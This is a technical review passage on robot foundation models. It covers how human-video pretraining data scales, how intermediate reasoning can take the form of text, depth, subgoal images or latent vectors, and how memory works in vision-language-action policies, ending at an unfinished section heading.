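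A robot policy also has a loss that researchers can plot against data, usually the error in predicting recorded actions. But this error is an unreliable measure of whether the robot completes its task. Suppose the demonstrator carried a cup to the sink, passing to the right of a jar. A policy that passes to the left has a large error, even though the cup still reaches the sink. If the policy instead copies the whole path to within a millimeter but opens the gripper slightly too early, the cup breaks despite the tiny error. Measuring success directly takes many trials. With 100 attempts at a task that a robot completes half the time, the measured success rate can easily be ten percentage points too high or too low, which is larger than many improvements.

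It is also unclear what D should count. Ten hours of folding the same shirt on the same table probably teach a policy less than one hour in each of ten homes. Lin, Hu and colleagues tested this in *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024), with more than 40,000 demonstrations from hand-held grippers and more than 15,000 trials on real robots. Performance in new places and with new objects rose roughly as a power law in the number of places and objects in the training data. More demonstrations with the same object in the same place soon stopped helping. AgiBot-World has eight times as many hours as DROID, but davidlxu lists 106 scenes for it and 564 for DROID, so it may not be the richer collection for every purpose.

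### EgoStudy: up to 1,848 hours of human video

Yuan and colleagues designed EgoStudy to isolate the effect of human video on both VLAs and world-action models. They kept the robot data fixed at 273 hours from a real two-armed robot with five-fingered hands and 81 hours from a simulated humanoid. They trained each kind of model with 1%, 3%, 10%, 30% or 100% of their human video, or roughly 18 to 1,848 hours. Human video always made up 75% of the training examples and the training length was the same, so models with less video repeated it more often. The experiment therefore measures the value of new human recordings, not of longer training.

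| Change from 1% to 100% of the human video | VLA | World-action model |
|---|---|---|
| Error in wrist position, real robot | −20.2% | −18.8% |
| Error in wrist position, simulated robot | −14.6% | −9.6% |
| Success in simulation after fine-tuning | 38.3% → 43.8% | 39.6% → 45.4% |

The wrist predictions clearly improved, but the gains in success are less certain. They amount to 13 and 14 additional successes per 240 trials, few enough that chance could explain either one. Yuan and colleagues conclude that VLAs benefit more from additional human video, but they base this on prediction error, and the world-action model had the slightly larger gain in success.

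More video did not consistently improve predictions of how the wrist turned or where the fingertips went. Yuan and colleagues suspect that hand tracking is too inaccurate to capture such small movements, and that human and robot hands need different adjustments to keep hold of an object. This fits Brooks's argument that video leaves out what robots need to learn finger movements, though better tracking might still help.

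Both kinds of model also made better predictions when each clip contained one complete action, and when its caption described the action in detail instead of with one verb and one noun. Models trained on EgoDex alone had errors 2.8 to 5.7 times as large as those of models trained on a similar amount of mixed video. The robot data in this comparison also differed, so the effect of video variety alone is unknown.

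Network size mattered for world-action models but not for VLAs. VLAs with four and eight billion parameters improved by similar amounts. A world-action model with a 14-billion-parameter video backbone also improved, but additional human video did little to improve the robot predictions of one with a five-billion-parameter backbone. The researchers suggest that a VLA only has to learn movements that people and robots share, while a world-action model also has to learn what each kind of hand looks like.

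### GEN-0 and its successors: up to half a million hours

Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* reported a scaling law for a much larger dataset in November 2025. The company had 270,000 hours of recordings and was adding 10,000 a week. It pretrained models on different amounts of this data and then fine-tuned each on the same 16 sets of tasks, including building with Lego and packing fast food. The prediction error after fine-tuning fell as a power law in the amount of pretraining data, with the same formula OpenAI used for text.

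Models with one billion parameters soon stopped improving, while those with six and seven billion kept improving. Generalist also tested the models on real robots, with evaluators who didn't know which model was in control, and found that more pretraining made them more successful. The benefit was significant even with 5.6 hours of recordings for fine-tuning, though the best results came from more than 550 hours.

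Generalist found that quality and variety mattered more than volume. It also compared eight pretraining datasets. For a group of practical applications, one dataset led to the highest prediction error of the eight but ranked first on reverse KL divergence, which compares the spread of movements that a model would produce with the recorded movement. A company that bought data based on one measure could therefore reject the dataset that ranks best on the other.

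GEN-1 followed in April 2026, when Generalist said that the pretraining data for both models came from devices worn by people and included no robot data. For each task below, GEN-1 learned from about an hour of robot data.

| Success rate | No pretraining | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuums | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |

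The first two columns are strong evidence that data recorded without robots can help them. The step from GEN-0 to GEN-1 is weaker evidence about scaling, because the company also introduced new algorithms and let the robots learn from practice. The company acknowledges that other tasks did not reach 99%.

The next model, GEN-1.5, can attempt a task after receiving a single demonstration as input, without any change to its parameters. tbreak reports an average success rate of 59% on ten short tasks, such as opening jars and unzipping pencil cases. Fine-tuning on five minutes of data raised the rate to 83%. Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* attributes the ability to learn from one demonstration to the pretraining data, since the company had not explicitly trained for it.

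### DYNA-2: a million hours

Dyna Robotics went further in August 2026 with *Dyna-2: A 1-Million-Hour Scaling Law for World-Action Models*, a technical report that describes pretraining on up to a million hours of first-person video, or about 170 years of waking life. Dyna Robotics says in its press release that the model learns from "video data alone". This means that pretraining included no robot data, but it did include actions. According to topicqueue, the company used hand tracking to label wrist positions and grasps.

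The researchers trained the model on 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and a million hours, with the same mixture of sources each time. They then measured how well it predicted the recorded actions in new human video and in robot recordings of 39 tasks. For these two curves, no robot moved. In a separate test, they fine-tuned each version with at most ten hours of robot data per task and ran it on real robots. gmagazine gives the results:

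| Hours of human video | Error on human recordings | Error on robot recordings | Average score on 14 real tasks | Turning a key in a lockbox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.062 | 0.180 | 20% | 0% |
| 10,000 | 0.057 | 0.174 | 28% | 0% |
| 100,000 | 0.056 | 0.124 | 45% | 0% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.054 | 0.117 | 53% | 90% |

For robot recordings, the fitted scaling law is

error = 0.306 · D⁻⁰·⁰⁷¹³

with D in hours. It predicts a 15% reduction for every tenfold increase in video. The measured reductions were 3%, 29% and 6%, so most of the improvement came in one step, and the curve rests on only four points. This matters for the company's plan to reach ten million hours. The formula predicts an error of 0.097 there, but another reduction of 6% would bring it only to 0.110.

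The lockbox task shows that error and success are only loosely connected. The last tenfold increase in human video barely changed the average error, but the robot went from never turning the key to turning it nine times in ten. The average score across all 14 tasks rose with each increase in video, which is better evidence than the error curve that more human video helps a real robot. But the largest amount of video gave the best result on only nine of the tasks.

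Another experiment separated the effect of video from that of action labels. The researchers kept 50,000 hours of labeled video and added up to 50,000 hours without labels, for which the model only had to predict future frames. The error on robot recordings fell from 0.340 to 0.120, while the error on human recordings rose by about 4%. The added video didn't help the model predict people's actions, but it made what the model had learned more useful for robots. This is hard to reconcile with EgoStudy's suggestion that predicting frames may limit how well a model scales. But EgoStudy tested less than 2,000 hours of video, and the two teams used different models, so neither result refutes the other.

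Topicqueue notes that Dyna Robotics designed, ran and scored its own tests, and has released neither the model nor the data. But 27 of the 39 robot tasks come from a public dataset, so others could repeat part of the experiment with their own models. *ZimaBlue* provides some independent support. When its developers increased their video from 60,000 to 120,000 hours, success on unfamiliar real tasks rose from 66.9% to 77.8%.

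### The dispute over substitutes

In *Sporks of AGI* (2025), Sergey Levine, a Berkeley professor and co-founder of Physical Intelligence, made the best-known argument against relying on such data. He compares simulation, human video and hand-held grippers to a spork, which is meant to work as both a spoon and a fork but does neither job well.

Levine argues that because a substitute differs from the robot, developers have to map one to the other, for example by matching human fingers to a gripper. The policy can then learn only behavior that is possible for both. A person can roll a pen between the fingers, but this is useless to a robot with two flat fingers, and the robot may have good solutions of its own that no person would demonstrate. Levine adds that a more capable model is also better at distinguishing the two kinds of data, so it can learn separate behaviors for human hands and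 robots, with little transfer between them. Developers can hide the differences, for instance by removing a camera view, but this also removes information that the robot could have used. Levine concludes that robot data has to remain the foundation and that other sources can supplement it, as web data does.

Later evidence contradicts part of this. If Levine were right about capable models, human and robot images should produce increasingly different internal vectors. Yuan and colleagues measured the distance between the two groups, relative to the spread within each. In the VLA, this distance shrank as they added human video. In the world-action model, it did not shrink consistently, so Levine's concern may still apply there.

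*Emergence of human to robot transfer in vision-language-action models* (Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025), a Physical Intelligence study that Levine co-wrote, also found that the vectors became more alike. The researchers pretrained VLAs on robot data of varying diversity, then trained them on human video and robot data together. Human video helped much more when the pretraining had covered many scenes, tasks and robots. With enough variety, adding human video nearly doubled performance in situations that appeared only in that video. This supports Levine's view that robot data should come first, but also suggests that a stronger model makes better use of human video.

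GEN-1 is the most direct challenge because its pretraining included no robot data, but it is a limited one. Generalist's pincers are much closer to a robot's gripper than a bare hand is, and GEN-1 needed an hour of robot data for every task. Yuan and colleagues also cite *HumanScale* (2026), in which carefully selected human demonstrations worked better for pretraining than an equal amount of robot data. In all these cases the developers used robot data at some stage, so the dispute is now mostly about how much robot data is needed and at what stage. Levine's objection remains strongest for fine finger movements, which did not consistently improve with more human video in EgoStudy.

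Developers care about what data costs as well as how useful each hour of it is. If an hour of video from a head-mounted camera costs a tenth as much as an hour of teleoperation, it is the better purchase even if the robot learns only a fifth as much from it. The exception is anything the robot can't learn from video at all, such as how hard to press.

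## What form intermediate reasoning should take

More varied data can improve how a policy responds to what the robot observes. Developers can also have the model work something out before it moves. A language model reasons in the medium in which it answers, since its chain of thought and its answer both consist of words. A robot's answer is a movement, so its intermediate reasoning can be a sentence, a path across the camera image, a picture of the goal or a set of internal vectors. With r for the intermediate reasoning, the policy becomes

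π(A | o) = Σᵣ p(r | o) · p(A | o, r)

In practice, the model generates one piece of reasoning, r, and acts on it. This reasoning helps if the model can produce it quickly and correctly, and if it narrows down which movement is right. These aims often conflict. The phrase "open the door" is easy to produce but fits thousands of movements, while a picture of the open door fits far fewer but is harder to get right.

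Suppose a robot has to put a carton of milk in a closed fridge. Its reasoning at the start might look like this:

| Form | What it might contain | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Text | "Open the fridge door" | Where and how to grip the handle |
| Box and path | The handle's outline and a curve for the gripper to follow | The distance to the handle, and how hard to pull |
| Depth | The rough distance to each part of the scene | Which part matters |
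| Subgoal image | The same kitchen with the door open | The movement that leads there |
| Latent vectors | Numbers that the action module has learned to use | What the numbers mean to a person |

### Text

In embodied chain-of-thought (ECoT, 2024), a VLA writes out a plan and the positions of objects before it generates action tokens. For the milk, it might write that the door is closed, that the robot should open it first, and where the handle is in the image. The action tokens follow in the same sequence, so they can depend on every word. The developers used Google's Gemini to label existing recordings automatically with plans and object positions. *RoboInter1.5* (2026), which presents a large set of human-checked labels, criticizes such labels for matching the physical scene imprecisely.

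Long texts are slow to generate. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VisualThink-VLA*, measured 8.4 seconds per step for ECoT on BridgeData V2, a public robot dataset. A robot that takes 50 commands a second would need about 420 commands in that time. Gao, Zhang and colleagues also argue that irrelevant words can interfere with predicting the action.

A subtask is a much shorter form of reasoning. Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025) used subtasks, and π0.7 still does. The developers divide recordings into segments and describe each one in words, such as "open the fridge door". While the robot works, a second model of the same design chooses the next subtask from the camera images, the overall task and the subtasks so far, and π0.7 receives it as part of its prompt. The two models run in parallel, so the arm doesn't have to wait for the next subtask.

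In the air fryer test, π0.7 did much better when step-by-step instructions split the task into subtasks than when it received a single request. But subtasks leave out spatial detail. Ai and colleagues point out that "open the fridge door" doesn't specify how the arm should grasp the handle. Wu, Matsushima and Ota (2026), in *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action*, add that text is also vague about time. If opening the door takes five seconds, a 50-hertz robot executes 250 commands, which π0.7 would generate in 10 to 17 chunks. The subtask is the same for every chunk, so it gives little information about which movement should come next.

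### Points, boxes, paths and depth

Spatial reasoning can specify the handle's position directly, but the labels are hard to get because most robot recordings contain only images, commands and an instruction. *RoboInter1.5* adds them to more than 230,000 existing recordings from 571 scenes. Annotators cut each video into clips, assign each clip to one of 15 basic skills and describe it, starting from a draft by ChatGPT. They also mark the frame in which the gripper first touches the object. A segmentation program then outlines the object and follows it through the video, and people check the result.

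Other labels follow from these. The gripper's position in the contact frame shows where to grasp the object, and the object's position at the end of the clip shows where to put it. To draw the gripper's path, software projects its recorded 3D positions onto the image. If the camera's parameters are missing, the software instead detects the gripper in the video and tracks it.

A vision-language model can learn to predict these labels, but its predictions are often wrong. The table gives results for one model with seven billion parameters, before and after training on the new labels. A predicted box counts as correct under a lenient standard: its overlap with the true box must be more than a tenth of the area the two cover together.

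| What the model has to locate | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| The object | 51.2% | 75.1% |
| Where to grasp it | 14.7% | 37.8% |
| Where to put it | 38.2% | 56.9% |
| The gripper | 10.2% | 62.0% |

This matters most when a separate action module relies on the boxes. In one version of the *RoboInter1.5* system, the module trains on the true labels but receives the planner's predictions when the robot acts. If the planner marks the fridge's hinge instead of the handle, the module has not been trained to ignore the mistake.

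MolmoAct, a model from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, predicts depth and then a path before it acts. Lee, Fang and colleagues (2025) note in *MolmoAct* that a person can steer the robot by editing this path. In the fridge example, someone could redraw it so that the arm avoids a vase on the way to the handle.

MolmoAct's successor, MolmoAct2, has a version called MolmoAct2-Think that predicts only depth as its intermediate reasoning. To make the depth labels without human annotators, Fang, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *MolmoAct2*, used an existing program to estimate the distance to every point in each camera image and a second network to compress the result into a 10-by-10 grid. Each cell contains one of 128 learned codes, so the model can predict the scene's depth as 100 tokens.

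Most of a kitchen stays the same from one moment to the next, so the model updates only the cells that have changed. For cell i at time t, let d be the newly estimated code and b the code that the model keeps:

bᵢ(t) = dᵢ(t) if similarity < 0.996, otherwise bᵢ(t − 1)

The similarity measures how closely the cell's part of the image matches the same part of the previous image, and equals 1 if nothing has changed. The model predicts d in use, but during training d comes from the depth program. If the arm moves in front of 20 cells as it reaches for the fridge, the model generates 20 new codes and reuses the other 80. This saves little when the camera itself moves, as on a robot driving toward the fridge.

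The action expert has access to the backbone's internal vectors for the depth tokens, the images and the instruction. To prepare it for wrong depth predictions, Fang and colleagues replaced 10% of the depth codes with random ones during fine-tuning. They also gave each layer a learned gate that controls how strongly depth influences the action. The gates start almost closed, so at first the model acts much as it would without depth.

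On LIBERO, MolmoAct2-Think succeeded 98.1% of the time, compared with 97.2% for MolmoAct2 without depth. The difference is 18 successes in 2,000 attempts, which could be due to chance, though the largest gain came on the longest tasks. Without the random codes and the gates, the success rate was 97.65%, so the gain was half as large.

Fang and colleagues found that depth also slowed the model from 55.8 actions a second to 12.7 on a data-center processor. A chunk of ten actions therefore takes 787 milliseconds to generate instead of 179. LIBERO's simulated robot takes ten actions a second, so the next chunk is still ready in time. A real robot that takes 50 commands a second would use up the chunk in 200 milliseconds and then have to wait for the next one.

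VisualThink-VLA does its spatial reasoning without generating tokens. Ready-made vision programs extract information about the scene, and a small network called a router selects what the robot needs at each step. Another small network converts the selection into a few vectors for OpenVLA, whose parameters stay fixed. Each step took 0.37 seconds on BridgeData V2, while ECoT took about 23 times as long. To train the router, Gao and colleagues measured how much each kind of information affected the policy's decisions, and people reviewed the resulting labels.

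### Subgoal images

In its simplest form, a subgoal image needs no extra annotation, because every recording already contains the later frames. CoT-VLA, a 2025 model, generates a future image as a series of tokens and then the actions. Fang and colleagues list its success rate on LIBERO as 83.9%, compared with 76.5% for OpenVLA. The difference was largest on long tasks, at 69.0% against 53.7%. But the robot can't move until the model has generated the whole image.

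π0.7 leaves the drawing to a separate model with 14 billion parameters, which Ai and colleagues adapted from BAGEL, an openly available image generator. It receives the current images from up to three cameras, the subtask and the episode metadata, such as the desired quality. It then draws the scene from each of these cameras as it should look at the end of the subtask. For the fridge, the main view might show the open door, while a wrist camera's view shows the fingers around the handle. The wrist view supplies the detail that "open the fridge door" leaves out.

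The developers trained the image model to produce the last frame of each labeled segment. They used robot recordings and first-person human video, and added image-editing and video datasets to preserve what BAGEL had learned from the web. The timing of the labels mattered a great deal because if an annotator ends the "open the door" segment too late, the last frame may already show the robot reaching for the milk.

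π0.7 itself had to learn to use the images. Ai and colleagues included them in only a quarter of its training examples, because the model learns much faster when it has them. With both the present and a future image, it only has to infer the movement between the two, the same inverse dynamics problem that some world-action models solve. In 30% of the examples with images, they left out the subtask text, so that π0.7 also learned to act from the picture alone.

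The developers trained the robot model on both real and generated subgoal images. A quarter of the real images came from the end of the segment, and the rest came from a random moment up to four seconds ahead. Real images alone would have prepared the robot model poorly for generated ones, which may contain flaws such as a slightly bent handle or a blurred finger. The developers therefore had the image model generate many subgoals for the training recordings and used them in place of the real future frames.

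The program requests new subgoal images whenever the subtask changes, or after four seconds if it doesn't. Generating each set takes 1.25 seconds on four H100 data-center processors, even after the developers reduced the precision of the calculations. π0.7 keeps moving with the old images until the new ones arrive. A subgoal can therefore be based on camera images that are more than five seconds old. This does little harm if the fridge stays where it is, but the subgoal could become misleading if someone closes the door or takes the milk.

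The benefit depended on the task:

| Test of π0.7 | Effect of adding subgoal images |
|---|---|
| Simple instructions, such as "pick up the spoon" | π0.7 already succeeded without them |
| Complex instructions, such as "pick up the fruit on the largest plate" | Further improvement |
| Moving food from the microwave to the fridge, against the pattern in the training data | Essential for success |
| Folding laundry on arms that had no folding data | Significant improvement |
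| Long unfamiliar tasks with spoken coaching | Improvement |
| Short unfamiliar tasks, such as spinning a desk fan | About the same |

Even without the images, π0.7 did much better than π0.5 and π0.6 on complex instructions, so the images account for only part of its lead. They seem to help most when the instructions are hard to interpret or the robot's body is unfamiliar. Ai and colleagues suggest that, in the folding test, the image model could predict how the cloth and grippers should look with the new arms, and that π0.7 then used the picture as a hint.

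### Latent vectors

In latent reasoning, the model produces a few internal vectors and passes them straight to the action module. This avoids writing long texts or generating images, which is slow. The main problem is how to train the vectors, since nobody can write down their correct values.

In *Latent Reasoning VLA*, Bai, Lyu and colleagues (2026) start from written reasoning and gradually remove the words. They generate the labels for their model, LaRA-VLA, automatically. A vision-language model identifies the object to handle, and software divides each recording into stages wherever the gripper opens or closes. The vision-language model then describes each stage, and other programs draw a box around the object. Directions such as "left" or "up" come from the gripper's path.

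Training has three stages. In the first, the model learns to write this reasoning as text. It also predicts the vectors z that the image encoder will produce for the next camera image, with the loss

L = ‖ẑ(t + 1) − z(t + 1)‖₁

where ẑ is the prediction and the bars stand for the sum of the absolute differences. In the second stage, the program replaces more and more of the words with vectors, until no text is left. No label specifies what these vectors should contain. They have to carry whatever helps the model predict the next image and the action, which may include the position of the fridge handle even if the original text never gave it exactly. In the third stage, an action expert learns to turn the vectors into movement by flow matching.

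LaRA-VLA cut the delay by up to 90% compared with models that write out their reasoning, and Bai and colleagues report higher success rates than other leading VLAs. Fast-ThinkAct, another model from 2026, also compresses written reasoning into vectors, but Bai and colleagues say it still represents the visual part of its reasoning as separate tokens.

Wu and colleagues don't use written reasoning at all. Their model generates a few vectors, which they call thoughts, one after another, then uses all of them to produce the actions. They worry that such vectors could improve predictions on familiar data without containing anything generally useful. As a check, they require a second copy of the model to act on the same thoughts. The training loss is

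L = L_flow + L_code + λ · L_verify

L_flow is the usual flow-matching loss. L_code trains the model to compress each thought into a code from which it can recover the thought, and keeps the codes close to a standard normal distribution. L_verify is the second copy's error in predicting the same actions from the same codes, and λ sets its weight.

The check is weaker than it sounds, because the second copy's parameters are a running average of the first one's. That copy is a slightly older version of the same model, so it probably interprets the codes in nearly the same way. A separately trained model might not be able to use them.

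Wu and colleagues tested the method on LIBERO-PRO, which changes the LIBERO tasks in four ways. Averaged over its four groups of tasks, the success rates were:

| What changes | π0.5 | Continuous Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| The objects' appearance | 86.0% | 84.6% |
| The wording of the instruction | 94.5% | 94.9% |
| The objects' positions | 26.8% | 39.3% |
| The task itself | 24.8% | 37.1% |

The gains came in tests where the robot has to change its movement. A policy can pass the first two tests by repeating a memorized movement, but not the last two. On two real robots, the new model's average subtask success was 40.4% and 26.3% higher than π0.5's. The new model also makes later action chunks depend on earlier ones, unlike π0.5, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the thoughts.

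### Comparing the forms

Published scores make a poor ranking of these methods, as Fang and colleagues' list of LIBERO results shows:

| Model | Reasoning before acting | Success on LIBERO |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | None | 76.5% |
| CoT-VLA | Future image | 83.9% |
| ThinkAct | Text | 84.4% |
| MolmoAct | Depth and path | 86.6% |
| π0 | None | 94.2% |
| MolmoAct2 | None | 97.2% |
| MolmoAct2-Think | Depth | 98.1% |

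The three older reasoning models all beat OpenVLA, but π0, which does not use reasoning, beat them by at least seven percentage points. OpenVLA reached 97.1% with the OpenVLA-OFT recipe, which changed how it produces and learns actions. These design choices affect the scores far more than the form of reasoning does, so a fair comparison has to keep them fixed.

*RoboInter1.5* is designed for such comparisons. One version of its policy uses the labels only by starting from a vision-language model trained on them, another generates the reasoning and the actions in one network, and a third has a separate planner that can pass on its results as text or draw them on the image. *RoboInter1.5* reports that the labels improved both the predicted actions and the robot's success when it acted. It also reports that raw coordinates gave too little guidance to a video model trained to follow a gripper's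 path, and that drawing the path on a blank image worked better. Pretraining teaches a vision model what lines in pictures look like but exposes it to few lists of coordinates.

Two studies reached conflicting results on whether reasoning about depth is useful. Gao and colleagues first gave VisualThink-VLA six kinds of information: object locations, edges, recent motion, spatial relations, depth and object outlines. They dropped depth and outlines because the router rarely selected either and both added delay for little gain. Fang and colleagues made depth the only form of reasoning in MolmoAct2-Think. The results may differ partly because VisualThink-VLA adds depth to a finished model with fixed parameters, while MolmoAct2-Think learns to predict depth throughout its later training. But the gain in MolmoAct2-Think was so small that the two results may not differ much.

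Researchers also disagree about subgoal images. Wu and colleagues argue that these images show where the robot should end up but not what it should do now. Ai and colleagues found that π0.7 learned much faster with them, so the images must contain a lot of information about the movement. How much they contain probably depends on how far in the future the image is set. An image from half a second later almost determines the movement, while an image of the open fridge is consistent with many ways of pulling the door. π0.7 receives both kinds in training, but when the robot acts, the image model always generates the end of the subtask.

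Errors are a problem for every form of intermediate reasoning that the robot acts on. To address this, Fang and colleagues use random depth codes, and Ai and colleagues use generated images, to train the action module on flawed reasoning. *RoboInter1.5* similarly disturbs the paths and boxes used to train its video model. Such training can teach a model to tolerate small errors, such as a blurred handle in an image, but probably not larger ones, such as an image in which the wrong door is open.

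People can correct some forms more easily than others. Someone who reads "open the oven door" can tell the robot that the milk belongs in the fridge, and someone with no knowledge of robotics can redraw MolmoAct's path. A subgoal image is easy to check but harder to edit. People can neither check nor edit latent vectors, although probes like those Jiang and colleagues used on π0.5 might recover some of their content. This may be acceptable for a robot that has to react quickly and rarely gets help, but it is a bigger drawback in a home, where the person giving the instructions may want to know what the robot is about to do.

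## Whether a robot must reason before it acts, and how it remembers

Writing out reasoning delays a robot's next movement, which is worthwhile only if the movement depends on the text. *TacitVLA* (Lu, You and colleagues, October 2026) distinguishes three uses of reasoning text, only one of which requires the robot to wait.

In training, the text is a target. A model that learns to write "the fridge door is closed" has to represent the door in its internal vectors, which the action expert can also use. On long tasks, the text can also serve as memory, since a note that the milk is in the fridge remains available after the door has closed. When the robot acts, the text can be an input to the current action, and this use causes the delay. In the tabletop and driving models that Lu and colleagues trained, generating the text took 53–70% of the time per action chunk when the action depended on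 it.

### Learning from text that the robot never writes

*Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning* (Chen, Belkhale and colleagues, 2025) compared several explanations of why embodied chain of thought (ECoT) helps. Learning to write the text may improve the model's internal vectors, having the text as a guide may make the movements easier to learn, or the extra tokens may let the network do more computation. The researchers trained small VLAs on the same demonstrations in different ways, then had them act without writing any reasoning.

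| How the reasoning entered training | Change in success compared with a standard VLA |
|---|---|
| The model learned to write it first, then learned actions | +5.4% |
| The model learned both at once, in separate examples | +1.9% |
| The model received it as input but did not learn to write it | +2.9% |
| Meaningless tokens took its place | −3.8% |

These results come from LIBERO-90, a set of 90 simulated tasks. A recipe called reasoning dropout did better still. It trains the model to write reasoning before its actions but leaves the reasoning out of some examples, so the model can also act without it. The model succeeded 89.4% of the time without writing any reasoning, compared with 90.8% for full ECoT. The main benefit in simulation therefore seems to come from learning to write meaningful text, since extra tokens alone made the policy worse.

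Full ECoT remained the best method on a real robot, though it was about three times slower. The model trained with reasoning dropout could run with or without the reasoning text. On the real robot, it picked up the wrong object or hit an obstacle less often with the text on. Chen, Belkhale and colleagues suspect that the LIBERO-90 tasks vary so little that the model can memorize the reasoning, while the more varied real tasks still require it to work things out.

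### Hiding the reasoning from the action expert

Lu and colleagues point out that earlier comparisons often changed several things at once, such as the mixture of training data or the way the model produced actions. Their own comparison depends on an attention mask. In networks of this type, each position computes its vector partly from the vectors at other positions, and the mask determines which ones it can use. With c for the context (the images, the instruction and usually the robot's state) and r for the reasoning text, they trained three versions of each policy:

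- No Reasoning: π(A | c). The backbone never learns to write r.
- Explicit Reasoning: π(A | c, r). The backbone learns to write r, and the action expert uses it.
- TacitVLA: π(A | c). The backbone learns to write r, but the mask hides it from the action expert.

Explicit Reasoning and TacitVLA train on the same sequences with the same loss. If TacitVLA does better than No Reasoning, training on the reasoning text must have helped by shaping the backbone.

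This is likely to work. When the robot acts, the model generates r from c alone, so r can't contain any information that c lacks. Generating r can only give the network extra steps of computation. A language model needs such steps for long multiplication, but deciding to open a closed fridge is probably simple enough for a single pass.

| | No Reasoning | Explicit Reasoning | TacitVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
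| Success on LIBERO | 98.5% | 98.1% | 98.6% |
| Success on LIBERO-Plus | 67.6% | 73.5% | 72.9% |
| Delay per action chunk on LIBERO | 147 ms | 495 ms | 147 ms |
| Score in simulated driving | 46.4% | 52.3% | 52.5% |
| Delay per trajectory in driving | 127 ms | 269 ms | 127 ms |

The standard LIBERO tasks are too easy to show differences between the versions. LIBERO-Plus has 10,030 cases that vary the camera position, the lighting, the robot's starting position and other conditions. In these cases, TacitVLA kept nearly all the benefit of reasoning without the delay. The robot executes five actions from each chunk, which takes 250 milliseconds. TacitVLA has the next chunk ready by then, but Explicit Reasoning does not.

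Results varied by condition, which the averages don't show. When the camera had moved, Explicit Reasoning succeeded 51.5% of the time, compared with 42.2% for TacitVLA and 41.0% for No Reasoning. With noise in the images, TacitVLA led 60.0% to 51.1%. Lu and colleagues trained each version only once on this data, so these differences could come from the mask or from chance in training.

The driving test used 3.8 million recorded events, each with a short explanation, such as staying in the lane and looking for a gap because a car is overtaking on the left. The models drove through 441 simulated scenes. TacitVLA and Explicit Reasoning each passed about 56% of them, and No Reasoning passed 50%. But TacitVLA covered only 0.87 kilometers for each at-fault collision or departure from the road, the same as No Reasoning, while Explicit Reasoning covered 1.01. TacitVLA had at-fault collisions in 6.7%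 of scenes, against 5.5% for Explicit Reasoning, a difference of about five scenes. The simulator requests a new trajectory every 100 milliseconds, and none of the three models could compute one that quickly in real time.

The largest of these models has 3.9 billion parameters, the reasoning texts are short, and the models acted only in simulation. A larger model might, by writing out its reasoning, solve a problem it can't solve in one pass, such as working out the order in which to pack a full fridge. The real-robot results of Chen, Belkhale and colleagues are another reason for caution, as is Fast-WAM, which seemed to show that a robot doesn't need to predict video while acting, until other researchers tested the idea in less familiar conditions.

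Developers who want the action to depend on the text can also generate the text faster. *Fast ECoT* (2025) reuses parts of earlier reasoning and generates the other parts in parallel, which cuts the delay by up to 7.5 times. This relies on some of the reasoning staying valid for a while, as "the milk goes in the fridge" usually does even though the gripper's position keeps changing.

### Why robots remember so little

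A chatbot keeps the whole conversation in its context, often hundreds of thousands of tokens, and can refer back to any word of it. Most VLAs receive only the current camera images. In one common setup, π0.5 represents the images from two cameras as 512 tokens. Keeping one pair of images per second for a 15-minute task would take 460,800 tokens, and keeping 50 pairs per second would take about 23 million. A robot that needs its next action within a few hundred milliseconds can't process that many tokens.

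A robot without memory sometimes has to guess. In *MEM*, Torne, Pertsch and colleagues (2026) tested whether π0.6 could find an object that a person had hidden in one of four drawers. With the drawers closed, π0.6 found the object 25% of the time, as expected from chance. It also guessed when deciding whether to add another scoop of coffee.

Adding history to a policy's input can make imitation worse. A policy that receives its past movements can learn to repeat them instead of learning what in the scene caused the operator to move. Researchers call this causal confusion. If operators often paused before closing the gripper, the policy might learn to stay still whenever the arm is still, and never start again. Leaving out the past commands doesn't solve the problem, because a series of images also shows how the arm was moving.

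History can also add to compounding error, because a robot that has just dropped a cup has a past unlike any in the demonstrations.

Torne and colleagues found no such harm when they added memory to π0.6. The model performed as well as before on delicate tasks that don't require memory. They credit their training data, which includes internet videos and a mix of good and poor recordings at different speeds and control frequencies. Copying the last movement is probably a less reliable shortcut in such varied data.

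### Recent images and a written summary

Their system, MEM, uses images for the last few seconds and text for everything earlier. A high-level policy updates the text and chooses the next subtask, and a low-level policy produces the movement:

π(A, ℓ′, m′ | o, m, g) ≈ π_high(ℓ′, m′ | o, m, g) · π_low(A | o, ℓ′, g)

Here g is the overall task, m is the current summary, m′ is the updated summary and ℓ′ is the next subtask. For the low-level policy, the observations o include a short sequence of past images. If the robot has put a plate away and then picks up a bowl, the updated summary includes both actions.

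MEM's encoder relates the patches within each image to each other, as an ordinary encoder does, but every fourth layer also relates each patch to the patch in the same position in earlier images. The encoder then drops the vectors for the earlier images, so the backbone receives no more tokens than it would for a single moment. With n patches per image and K images, relating every patch to every other would take n²K² comparisons in such a layer, while MEM's method takes Kn² + nK². For 1,000 patches and six images, that is about 6 million comparisons instead of 36 million.

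In pretraining, the model received six images spaced one second apart. The researchers later extended this to as many as 18 images covering 54 seconds. Adding memory only in this later stage worked noticeably worse, so a policy seems to need varied experience using its memory.

To create the written summaries for training, Torne and colleagues gave a language model the list of subtasks in each recording, marked as successes or failures, and asked it to keep only what still mattered. For example, it could replace a description of each bowl with "three bowls in the top right cabinet". Giving the robot a plain list of past subtasks instead of a summary worked significantly worse. In demonstrations, "pick up bowl" usually appears once, but a robot that keeps missing the bowl adds the same line again and again, so its list no longer resembles those in training. A summary avoids this problem because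 it doesn't change until the robot has picked up the bowl.

With both kinds of memory, the robot could clean a kitchen or collect the ingredients for a recipe, which required remembering events for up to 15 minutes. It sometimes kept washing the same plate without the past images, and it lost track of completed steps and open doors without the text. Recent images also helped it change its approach after a failure. The researchers trained the robot on recordings in which a person corrected a failed attempt, with the failure still in the robot's memory. It learned to try the other side when a fridge door didn't open one way, while a policy without memory often repeated the same mistake.

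### Comparing images, text and latent memory

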